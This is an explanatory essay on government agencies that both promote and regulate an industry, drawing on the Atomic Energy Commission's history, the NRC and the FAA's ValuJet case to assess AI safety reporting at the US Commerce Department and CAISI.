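# Agencies that both promote and regulate an industry, and the case of AI reporting at the US Commerce Department

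## What it means for one agency to promote and regulate an industry

Governments sometimes make one agency responsible for both helping an industry grow and keeping it from doing harm. The best-known American example is the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress split up in 1974, but aviation, offshore oil and export trade have had such agencies too. This arrangement now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a 2023 presidential order, since revoked, required AI developers to submit reports to the U.S. Department of Commerce, which exists largely to help American business.

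Suppose the law requires an American company to report its safety test results to Commerce, and the company reports that its newest model gave testers usable help in making a pathogen. The company wants to release the model next week, and the secretary of commerce has promised that American AI will win. The official who handles the report can demand more detail, have other experts repeat the tests, alert the agencies that handle biological threats, or do nothing. Every option except doing nothing may slow down a company whose success the department counts as its own.

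In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the department's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office that tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists CAISI's tasks, which include both evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks and ensuring "US dominance of international AI standards".

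A promotional mission is a duty or standing policy to help an industry grow, export or lead, whether it comes from a statute, a presidential order or the department itself. Regulation means making binding rules for an industry, checking whether firms obey them and punishing those that don't. An agency that must do both for the same industry has a combined mandate, usually called a "dual mandate" in aviation.

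An agency has a combined mandate only if it must promote and regulate the same industry. An office that inspects ferries would have one if it also had to fill them with passengers, but not if it also ran a maritime museum. Biber (2009) observes in *Too Many Things to Do* that all federal agencies have to cope with several goals, so having more than one job cannot be what sets these agencies apart. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) studied a broad set of US federal agencies and found that those with more programs perform worse, largely because they more often have to take conflicting stances toward the people or firms their programs deal with.

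### Capture, cost-benefit weighing and short budgets

When an agency with a combined mandate misses a danger, other explanations are usually on offer, and sometimes they are the right ones.

Suppose a ferry board's only job is safety, but the ferry companies hire away its friendlier inspectors and draft a lifeboat rule full of loopholes, which the board adopts. This is regulatory capture, which Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define as a consistent or repeated shift of regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They argue that anyone who alleges capture should give a definition of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong, and show that policy shifted away from it and that deliberate industry action was strong enough to have caused a good part of the shift. A combined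 mandate can weaken regulation without any such action. An official may go easy on a ferry line because the law tells her to increase ferry traffic, even if no one from the industry has lobbied her.

The two are harder to separate when it comes to measuring them. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading the public interest off the statutes that Congress has passed and the president has signed. If one of those statutes orders the agency to promote the industry, some leniency may be exactly what Congress asked for, and by this yardstick it is not capture at all. The remedy changes too. Stricter rules on gifts and job-hopping do little about an instruction that comes from the legislature. (An industry can of course exploit a promotional mission as well, by quoting it back at the regulator.)

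An agency can weigh an industry's costs against the benefits of regulation without having a mandate to promote that industry. Suppose a safety statute requires lifeboats only where the lives they would save justify the expense, and the ferry board exempts flat-bottomed boats on a pond three feet deep. The board has considered the companies' costs, but nobody will judge it by how many tickets they sell. The distinction is not sharp, however. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, a review of research on how governments organize regulatory agencies, point out that costs and benefits can form a single goal, efficient regulation, or can just as easily be split into two. A workable test is whether the agency answers to anyone for the industry's growth itself.

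A regulator may also miss problems because it lacks resources. A ferry board with two inspectors for three hundred boats will overlook a rotten hull even if it wants to find it. CAISI may have this problem too. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, while Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to write the center into law, put the need closer to $100 million a year. One way to tell a shortage from a combined mandate is to ask what more money would do. Hiring more inspectors would fix a shortage, but under a combined mandate the new inspectors would face the same contradictory orders. A small budget may still be deliberate, since the politicians who want an industry to grow also decide what its regulator can spend.

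### Where the two roles meet

Commerce has a combined mandate, but that fact is not very informative, because nearly every ministry or department is diverse enough to have missions that compete with its regulatory ones, as Carrigan and Poole observe. They also observe that the number of missions tends to fall from department to agency to division. It therefore matters at which level promotion and regulation are combined.

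The same official can be responsible for both promoting and regulating an industry. When one person runs an export campaign and also decides on penalties, that person weighs any trade-off between the two privately, so no one else can inspect it.

The same bureau can do both jobs, with different staff for each under one director. CAISI is close to this. It tests models for dangers, but it also serves as what the U.S. Department of Commerce calls industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government, and it represents American interests abroad against foreign rules that the department considers burdensome. CAISI is not a full regulator, because it can't compel anyone, but the staff who would have to tell a company bad news work for the same head as the staff who look after the company's interests.

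The two roles can also sit in separate bureaus of the same department, with the secretary settling disputes between them and influencing their budgets. At Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls and in 2024 proposed the rule that would have established regular AI reporting. It answers to the same secretary as the department's trade promoters. BIS also has a mixed purpose of its own. *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, lists economic objectives alongside national security and foreign policy.

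Finally, promotion and regulation can both fall to the president, to whom every department answers. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, an October 2026 Reuters story relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The same month, Donald Trump assigned his new AI czar, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal efforts to maintain American leadership in AI. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that some critics worry the center's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry, while others expect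 that being closer to the president would bring the center prominence and perhaps money.

Congress long tried to limit the president's control over some regulators by creating independent agencies, whose leaders the president could remove only for good cause. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of these protections against removal. Separating promotion from regulation below the president can therefore no longer do much about a conflict between the two roles at the presidential level.

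Separation at lower levels can be internal, with promotion and regulation in different offices under the same agency head or secretary, or structural, with the two in different agencies under different heads. Carrigan and Poole cite research suggesting that splitting an agency makes each part's work more transparent to elected officials. That seems right, if only because two agencies that disagree have to write to each other, and Congress can request that correspondence.

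### How an agency comes by its mission

An American agency gets its mission from several places, and they need not agree.

Congress sets an agency's tasks by statute and can add new ones long afterwards. Carrigan and Poole give the example of the Social Security Administration, which began by paying pensions. When Congress asked it to judge disability claims too, its staff had to become far more adversarial.

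An executive order lets a president direct how agencies use the powers that statutes already give them. A successor can cancel the order as soon as they take office, as Trump did in January 2025 with the 2023 order on AI reporting.

Congress and the president decide through the budget which of its assigned tasks an agency can afford to perform. Scholars whom Carrigan and Poole cite argue that Congress and presidents neglected the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, until it lacked the money to do its job properly.

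An agency's appointed leaders decide which of its tasks comes first. In 1981, Ronald Reagan made Michael Connolly, a lawyer with pro-industry views, general counsel of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The number of lawsuits it filed fell almost at once and rose just as abruptly when he left.

An office can also operate with little basis in law. CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and the House science committee approved Obernolte's bill only the following month. Until such a bill becomes law, a secretary can change much of the center's mission through a press release, roughly as Lutnick did.

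### What a reporting duty involves

A reporting duty legally requires companies to give the government specified information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national and international AI institutions. It sorts what a government might require of AI companies into four groups: notice before a very large training run, information about physical and computer security, reports of large data centers and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, and the results of safety tests.

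A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Engineers measure its size in arithmetic operations, and lawmakers have set cutoffs, called compute thresholds, to decide which developers a rule covers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training run exceeds 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and the 2023 US order set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026).

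*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains the appeal of training compute as a threshold: developers can estimate it before they build the model, fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to confirm it. The same report advises against relying on compute alone, because it predicts risk poorly and because better algorithms keep making old thresholds obsolete. More models also exceed a fixed threshold each year, since training compute has grown four to five times a year over the past decade, a figure cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). For a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date, the study's median forecast is that 14 to 16 models will fall within a factor of ten of that run, and that this number will stay fairly stable.

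The agency that runs such a system is the reporting regulator. Its work has seven steps, and it can fail at any of them without breaking the law.

| Step | What the regulator does | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who reports | Sets the size of model or data center that brings a company under the duty | Draws the line where hardly anyone crosses it |
| Deciding what they report | Writes the questions | Asks about computer security and not about dangerous abilities |
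| Collecting | Receives reports and chases the missing ones | Waits for companies to come forward |
| Verifying | Compares reports with evidence from elsewhere | Accepts the company's figures |
| Analysing and escalating | Works out what a report means and tells someone who can act | Leaves the warning with a junior analyst |
| Sharing or publishing | Passes findings to other agencies, Congress or the public | Keeps them in the building |
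| Penalising | Punishes false, late or missing reports | Spares a company it regards as a national champion |

Verification is technically the weakest step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking that a company's compute figures are accurate, or that it has disclosed every run it should have. Even an honest, well-funded regulator with no promotional mission would face the same gap, so a failure to verify a company's reports is poor evidence that an agency's loyalties are divided.

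Escalation and publication depend much more on what the people in charge want. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. It also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The Associated Press found that CAISI was still not publishing in November. Neither outlet established the reason. Possible motives include protecting American companies and keeping security weaknesses secret.

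### Why reporting differs from licensing

Under a licensing system, a company may not go ahead until the regulator agrees. One provision of the 2025 proposal for AI institutions would work this way, authorizing only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky systems. If the regulator does nothing, a company that needs a license has to wait, while one that only has to report can carry on. Under a reporting system, outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether an inactive agency is failing to act or has nothing to worry about.

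A licensing regulator that favors its industry has to sign an approval, which investigators can find after an accident. A reporting regulator mainly produces information, so it typically fails by not seeking information, not believing it or not passing it on. These failures leave much less of a record. In the pathogen case above, the official can fail without ruling that the model is safe, if she accepts the company's explanation as reasonable and decides that the biosecurity staff are too busy to consult.

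A combined mandate can do damage even when the agency decides correctly because, as Carrigan and Poole note, the mere existence of conflicting goals can undermine an agency's credibility. This is a serious handicap for a regulator that reports to Congress, because when Commerce says that an American model is not dangerous, the statement is useful only if Congress believes it.

Promotion and regulation may also conflict less over reporting than over licensing. A report by itself blocks nothing and costs a large developer little, so an official who wants the industry to prosper has less reason to resist asking for one. The official will be more tempted to hold back once a report contains something that would be expensive to act on.

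## The Atomic Energy Commission and its division in 1974

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was a licensing regulator, but its two best-known failures were in sharing information. In 1956 and 1971, its leaders learned of worrying findings about reactor safety and kept them from people who had a good claim to know.

### Three jobs for five commissioners

Congress created the AEC in 1946 to run a government monopoly on atomic energy. Its five commissioners mainly oversaw the secret production of nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies. The AEC kept the weapons program and took on two more jobs, encouraging commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards.

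*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) traces the AEC's promotional mission mostly to the fear of falling behind other countries, and rather little to concern about electricity supplies. Britain was making quick progress with reactors, and the Soviet Union might do the same. Commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and predicted that countries short of energy would drift toward the Soviets if the Soviets won it. American leaders also wanted to show that the science behind the hydrogen bomb could do some good. Walker and Wellock were both historians at the agency that took over the AEC's safety work, which may affect how they judge the AEC.

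Power companies were reluctant to build reactors because they cost more than coal plants, nobody expected quick profits, and the available insurance would not cover a bad accident. To persuade them, the AEC offered in January 1955 to do research for them in its national laboratories, subsidize some of their own research, and waive the charges for using government fuel for seven years. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC in Congress, thought this was too slow. Two members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, introduced a bill in 1956 that would have ordered the AEC to build six pilot plants itself, but it narrowly failed.

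Regulatory capture is an unlikely explanation for the AEC's early mistakes because it requires deliberate action by the industry. In the mid-1950s, politicians were pressing the AEC, and the AEC was pressing reluctant companies to build reactors.

The commissioners wanted safety rules that would protect the public without scaring off investors. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". He and his colleagues also understood that one serious accident could destroy the industry or set it back for years. The best argument for letting a promoter regulate is that it, too, would suffer badly from an accident. But an accident is a remote possibility, and the agency would be embarrassed at its next budget hearing if reactors weren't being built. Walker and Wellock conclude that AEC officials saw growth as more immediate than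 safety, though not more important, and found it easier to assume that safety questions would be resolved than that companies would build reactors.

### The reactor near Detroit

The AEC licensed reactors in two steps. A company first needed a construction permit, which required "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe but did not require a finished design. After building the plant, the company needed a second license to load fuel and run it. The AEC's regulatory staff and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed each application before the commissioners decided.

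In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor was to be a fast breeder, which makes more plutonium fuel than it consumes, and it was much more complex than the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. It was also the first project submitted under the AEC's demonstration program, so its success or failure would affect the AEC's reputation.

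The advisory committee told the commissioners privately that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. It doubted that the company could answer the open questions in the time it had planned, and urged the AEC to do more experiments with breeder reactors.

In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, went to the House to ask for more money. Clarence Cannon, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, suggested that the company did not intend to build anything. Strauss replied that it had already spent $8 million and would break ground on August 8, and that he would attend the ceremony. The AEC had not yet decided whether to allow the reactor. The next day Murray, who was also seeking research money, disclosed the advisory committee's doubts.

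The Joint Committee asked for the advisory committee's report. The law required the AEC to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed", but after long deliberation the AEC offered a copy only on condition of confidentiality, which the Joint Committee refused. Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, told Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, about the report, and Williams asked for it too. The reactor was to be built in Michigan, but the AEC told Williams that disclosing internal documents would be inappropriate. On August 2 the commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, with Murray against.

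The permit is easier to defend than the secrecy. The AEC's regulatory staff was more hopeful than the advisory committee because the company had agreed to run tests on the disputed points. The commissioners also labeled the permit "conditional", meaning that the company could not operate the plant until it had settled those points. But Commissioner Harold Vance admitted during the discussion that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit on such evidence, and explained that waiting "might delay a very important program". Officials seldom state a promotional motive so plainly on the record. Even if the majority was right about the engineering, people outside the AEC had little reason to trust its judgment.

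What happened to the plant doesn't settle the matter. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) report in their history of nuclear licensing reform, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, that a fault in the coolant circulation later melted 2 of its 103 fuel assemblies. No radiation escaped, and they think the incident never seriously tested the reactor's other protections. The advisory committee had in any case not predicted a meltdown, but had said, correctly, that it did not know enough.

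### The cooling tests of 1970 and 1971

By the mid-1960s utilities no longer needed persuading to buy nuclear reactors. They bought 4 in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Manufacturers designed plants of up to 1,000 megawatts, although nobody had run one much larger than 200.

A reactor's core keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water drains away, the core can melt. In small plants, engineers trusted the containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, to hold whatever came out. In October 1967, an AEC task force concluded that in larger plants such an accident could breach containment if the emergency cooling system failed to flood the core with fresh water. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling, but engineers had very little experimental evidence about how well it worked.

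The AEC had been planning an experimental reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor, to find out. The project fell years behind because of weak management, a design change and reduced funding. The AEC caused part of the shortfall itself. Over the complaints of its regulatory staff and the advisory committee, it moved money from the test reactor and other safety research on existing designs to the fast breeder, which its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called "a priority national goal". This is a clear example of how an agency that both promotes and regulates an industry can put promotion ahead of safety.

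 It required no cover-up, because the same commissioners controlled both budgets, and the question of whether emergency cooling worked simply stayed open for longer.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary experiments known as the semiscale tests. They heated a simulated core with electricity, let its cooling water escape as if a pipe had burst, and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the coolant, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

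The tests did not show that a real plant would melt, because the model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and its coolant channels were quite different. But no one had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the calculations engineers used to predict how full-sized reactors would behave.

People inside the AEC took the news seriously. Harold Price, who directed regulation, told a task force to write a paper on emergency cooling within a month, and Seaborg appealed to the White House budget office for more safety research money. Walker and Wellock recount that the AEC also tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. The news came at an awkward time. Utilities facing power shortages and the Joint Committee both wanted faster licensing, Seaborg was winning Richard Nixon's support for the breeder, and opponents were fighting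 several new plants.

In June 1971, before the task force had finished, the AEC published interim requirements for emergency cooling. They limited the heat a reactor could generate, which forced some plants to run at lower power. The AEC was more willing to cost the industry money than to admit how uncertain its experts were.

The results became public anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics founded two years earlier, attacked the interim requirements as vague, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the group's reservations. After 135 days of hearings, which produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, the AEC issued a rule that made small but important revisions to the interim one. That suggests the AEC's hasty engineering judgment had been roughly sound, in which case the secrecy damaged the agency's credibility for very little gain.

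A staff shortage explains some of this. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its caseload by about 600 percent, so delays and hurried decisions were to be expected. But overwork doesn't explain why the AEC withheld test results from Congress, or why it took money from safety research when its regulators were asking for more.

The AEC's promotional role also affected smaller disputes. When critics asked it to stop nuclear plants from overheating rivers, it answered that it had legal authority only over radiation, and the courts agreed. It then opposed bills that would have given it that authority unless they imposed the same conditions on coal and oil plants, because it feared that nuclear power would become less competitive. The argument was reasonable, but in making it the AEC was acting as an advocate for the industry.

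James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg in 1971, tried to change the AEC's course without waiting for a new law. He declined to appeal a court ruling that the AEC had made "a mockery" of the main environmental review law, and he told industry executives that October not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". Some environmentalists warmed to him, but public confidence in the AEC did not recover much.

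### Remedies short of a split

Congress had considered breaking up the AEC as early as 1956. After the Detroit affair, Anderson asked the Joint Committee's staff whether one agency should promote nuclear power and another regulate it. The staff advised against a split for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. The objection was fair, since few engineers understood reactors then, and most of those who did probably preferred building them to regulating them.

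Anderson settled for making reactor licensing more open. He proposed to make the advisory committee statutory, publish its reports on licensing cases, and require a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all of this, but Anderson attached it to a bill that the AEC badly wanted. The Price-Anderson Act of August 1957 provided $500 million of government accident insurance per reactor on top of the $60 million available from private insurers, and the AEC accepted the hearings to get the insurance. For once, the AEC's desire to promote the industry had helped Congress make it a more open regulator.

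The reform addressed little beyond the abuse of 1956. It made the advisory committee's opinions on particular reactors public, but it did not cover the semiscale results because they came from a laboratory.

Between 1961 and 1963 the AEC tried to separate regulation from development internally. It moved the regulatory staff from the general manager, who ran the development programs, to a director of regulation who reported directly to the commissioners. The commissioners still oversaw both. The Senate Committee on Government Operations called the regulatory side "weak and undernourished" in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), its report on the bill that ended the AEC. According to the report, regulation received 3.8 percent of the AEC's combined spending on civilian reactor development and regulation in 1969, and still only 14 percent in 1974. It had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff.

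The managers of safety research had stayed on the development side. To find out whether emergency cooling worked, the regulators depended on colleagues whose superiors were trying to build a breeder reactor. Separating an agency's regulators from its developers is of limited use if the regulators still depend on the development side for evidence.

### Why Congress divided the AEC

By 1974 the staffing objection was much weaker, because the AEC had enough regulators to transfer together to a new agency. The industry had also matured. Its 43 reactors produced 6 percent of the country's electricity, and the AEC projected 1,000 reactors by 2000. An agency could no longer claim that there would be nothing to regulate without its encouragement.

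Critics had been comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, and the Senate Committee on Government Operations acknowledged growing complaints of a "basic conflict" between the agency's roles as promoter and regulator. Concern about safety probably wouldn't have been enough to split the AEC, but the energy crisis of 1973 and 1974 added support from people who wanted more reactors.

Nixon had first proposed the split in June 1973, as part of a larger reorganization of energy and natural resources. After the Arab oil embargo, he asked Congress in a televised speech in November to consider the energy research agency separately, so it would pass sooner. He wanted one agency to develop every source of energy and make the country self-sufficient. The AEC's laboratories were the obvious core for it, and the regulators would then need a separate agency. Nixon also wanted an agency that could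 concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster.

The safety critics got their reform as part of an energy production bill. A budget office memo in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the file that Gerald Ford's staff assembled for his signature, lists consolidating energy research as the bill's first purpose and separating promotion from safety as its second. The House approved the final text by 372 votes to 1, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 93rd Congress > House > Vote 976*. Holifield, who sponsored the bill, had wanted in 1956 to make the AEC build reactors itself.

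President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the development and weapons programs. Both agencies opened on January 19, 1975, and the research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

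The Senate committee separated regulation from development more fully than the White House had planned. The original bill would have kept the AEC's regulatory division intact under a new name and left it dependent on the development agency or outside contractors for safety research. The committee insisted on a research office inside the new commission, and the final law included one. The research office accounts for much of the money the regulators gained. They had been due to receive $68 million inside the AEC in fiscal 1975, and the White House expected the NRC to have about $140 million. The development agency would have almost $4.2 billion, though that sum also paid for nuclear weapons.

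The committee's bill also required nuclear companies, their suppliers and their employees to report defects and violations promptly to the regulator, and required the regulator to report abnormal events promptly to Congress and the public. The AEC had usually been able to get information from the industry but had neglected to pass it on.

### The new commission and Three Mile Island

The NRC inherited its staff and procedures from the AEC, and its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. The staff kept doing the same work, but their superiors no longer had a reactor program to protect. Walker and Wellock regard this as a real gain, because development priorities could now less easily override a safety judgment.

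On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the core. Emergency cooling started as designed, but the control room readings were confusing, and the operators did not realize that they were losing coolant. They cut the emergency cooling back to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

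Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but no one had put the information together and passed it on. The NRC set up an office to review operating data only after the accident. The NRC had no mission to promote the industry, yet it failed at analysis and escalation, the steps where one might expect a combined mandate to cause failures.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission, chaired by John Kemeny, to investigate. It criticized the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety, and it found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top". This may be evidence that an agency's habits persist after the law changes. But an office with a long queue of applications could also concentrate on licensing whatever its officials feel about nuclear power. The Kemeny commission's finding doesn't show which explanation is right. Four years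 is a short time in which to change an organization's culture, though, so it seems fairer to conclude that splitting an agency works slowly than that it doesn't work.

After the accident the NRC became much stricter. It stationed two inspectors at every plant and tightened operator training, and by Longstreth and colleagues' count it issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. Critics now complained that the NRC was too cautious. They argued that a regulator responsible only for safety will always ask for another study, because it is blamed for accidents but not for power plants that are never built.

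Some evidence supports this. In 1994 several utilities paid the consulting firm Towers Perrin to assess the NRC. It found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41 percent of the plant employees it surveyed reported retribution for not going along with NRC requests. The regulated companies commissioned this study, so it deserves less weight, but the NRC's own inspector general found in 1995 that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to concentrate on what mattered most for safety. In 1997 Congress's auditors made nearly the opposite complaint, that the NRC tolerated declining performance at some plants, so an agency can evidently be too demanding and too lenient at the same time.

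The case that the NRC stifled nuclear power is weaker. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the time from construction permit to operating license did grow, from six years for the first reactor (1970 to 1976) to thirteen for the second (1974 to 1987). But construction costs had begun to rise sharply in the 1970s, and utilities had stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island. In the early 2000s Congress raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds to handle an expected wave of applications, but the industry did not revive.

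The AEC had not been quick either. Longstreth and colleagues find that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Walker and Wellock give a lower figure for 1970, just over 18 months. By either figure, reviews slowed while the AEC was promoting nuclear power, and utilities complained bitterly. Anyone who wants to speed up a regulator by giving it a promotional mission has to explain why that didn't work for the AEC.

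### Reform since 2024

Congress moved the NRC partway back toward promotion with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the agency to rewrite its mission statement to reflect the benefits of nuclear energy to society. This probably falls short of a combined mandate, because the change does not make the NRC answerable for how many reactors get built.

Donald Trump's Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, went further by ordering a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, with proposed rules due within nine months and final rules within 18. It also told the agency to reorganize so that it could handle applications faster. By July 2026 the NRC had more than 25 rulemakings under way. The administration openly sought to expand the reactor fleet, and had wanted several experimental reactors running by July 4, 2026.

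In June 2025 Trump also dismissed Chris Hanson, a sitting commissioner. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* notes that no president had dismissed an NRC commissioner before. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* has since made such dismissals easier. Separate agencies still promote and regulate nuclear power, as Congress arranged in 1974. But a commissioner who knows that the president wants reactors soon and can fire her may feel much the same pressure as Vance did in 1956.

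Supporters of the changes reply that the country can't expand nuclear power unless its regulator is ready to license modern designs in large numbers. They can add that delay also does harm, because other plants, often dirtier ones, must supply the electricity when a reactor never opens. The NRC's rules had indeed accumulated over decades, and had already been through several rounds of reform.

Criticism also comes from people who want more reactors. Longstreth and colleagues, writing for the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a nonprofit that promotes new energy technology, find that the recent reforms are producing real efficiency gains. But they fear that sweeping changes will make the public doubt the NRC's independence, and that investors and Congress will then back away from nuclear power. On this view, weakening the regulator also undermines efforts to promote the industry, which is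 a fair description of what happened to the AEC.

They recommend narrower measures, such as funding the NRC from general taxation instead of application fees and giving key offices enough staff. Two of their proposals would loosen requirements Anderson won in 1957, by abolishing mandatory hearings and having the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards concentrate on novel and high-risk questions rather than routine ones. The breeder near Detroit was novel, so the committee would still have reviewed it. People outside the agency would learn what the committee thought only if the rule making its reports public stayed in place.

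## The Federal Aviation Administration and its duty to promote aviation

Congress divided the AEC to separate the promotion of nuclear energy from its regulation. In 1996, it heard much the same complaint about the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it changed the wording of the statute instead of dividing the agency.

### The 1958 mandate

Until 1958, the main federal office for air safety, the Civil Aeronautics Administration, was part of the Commerce Department. That spring, military aircraft collided with civilian ones twice within a month. President Dwight Eisenhower asked Congress in June for a single agency to control the airspace, and Congress passed the law within three months, as Gelder (1959) recounts in *Air Law*. The resulting Federal Aviation Agency was independent until 1967, when it joined the new Department of Transportation and was renamed the Federal Aviation Administration.

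Crashes had prompted the Federal Aviation Act, but the act gave the agency duties beyond preventing them. Congress (1958) told the agency's administrator to regulate air commerce so as to "best promote its development and safety", and to treat the "promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics" as in the public interest. Another section directed him to foster aviation at home and abroad. Much of this language came from a 1938 law, written when airlines were small and unsteady. None of these provisions specified whether development or safety should come first if the two conflicted.

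Under its duty to promote aviation, the agency could study how the industry might grow, pay for work on better aircraft and engines, and plan airports. Grants for building airports became its largest promotional program. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Federal Aviation Administration Reauthorization Act of 1996* (1996) put them at $1.45 billion for that fiscal year. As a regulator, the agency approved aircraft designs, pilots and airlines, set the rules for flying, and enforced its requirements with inspections and penalties. The two duties were often compatible. A longer runway, for example, is good for both traffic and safety.

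Most FAA employees provide air traffic services rather than promote or regulate aviation. Of about 45,000 staff in 2025, more than 31,000 provided these services and about 8,000 regulated and oversaw safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025). This is one reason the FAA is harder to split than the AEC was, since air traffic has to keep moving during any reorganization.

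### The ValuJet crash

Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, which made it much easier for new airlines to enter the market, and by the 1990s the Transportation Department was helping them do so. In April 1996, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña announced that his department had certified 39 new jet airlines since early 1993 and that one passenger in seven flew because of low-fare carriers. The department had an office that helped applicants through the process. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Call for FAA to Change, From Ground Up* quotes Peña boasting that few mature industries had seen newcomers enlarge the market so much.

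ValuJet, which had started flying in October 1993, was one of these airlines. On May 11, 1996, its Flight 592 caught fire soon after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

The plane was carrying chemical oxygen generators, the canisters that supply passengers' emergency masks. They make oxygen through a reaction that gives off a lot of heat. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had given ValuJet the generators without packing or labeling them properly. They went into a class D cargo compartment, which was nearly airtight. It had no smoke detector or extinguisher because its designers expected any fire to use up the available oxygen and go out, but the generators kept supplying more.

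The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot write safety rules. It named three probable causes of the ValuJet crash: SabreTech's handling of the generators, ValuJet's poor oversight of its contractors, and the FAA's failure to require smoke detection and fire suppression in class D compartments. The board had recommended both in 1988, and it concluded that the plane would probably not have crashed if the FAA had followed that advice. The Los Angeles Times (1997) judged that the report criticized the FAA most harshly.

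The FAA had considered such a rule but dropped it because it thought the equipment would cost too much for the protection it offered. It required the equipment in 1998. Its earlier decision is only weak evidence against the combined mandate, since regulators without a promotional mission also weigh costs. Mary Schiavo, the Transportation Department's inspector general from 1990 to 1996, and a White House commission both attacked the FAA's reliance on cost-benefit reasoning, as Government Executive reported in *Flight Safety Worth the Price* (1997). An agency that wants airlines to grow may well be too quick to believe that safety measures are expensive, but a bad estimate doesn't prove that bias.

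The agency's handling of ValuJet itself is more revealing. In February 1996, the FAA began a 120-day special review of the airline because it had grown very fast and had four safety incidents in two months, according to FlightGlobal. FAA reports in February and early May indicated that ValuJet had problems and should be recertified. Time's *Does Air Safety Have a Price?* notes that another FAA report, issued nine days before the crash, found that low-cost carriers other than Southwest had a much higher accident rate than the major airlines. The Independence Institute's *Pena Leaves Town With Head High*, a hostile opinion piece, says Defense Department inspectors had rated ValuJet's maintenance oversight "Unsatisfactory" in August 1995.

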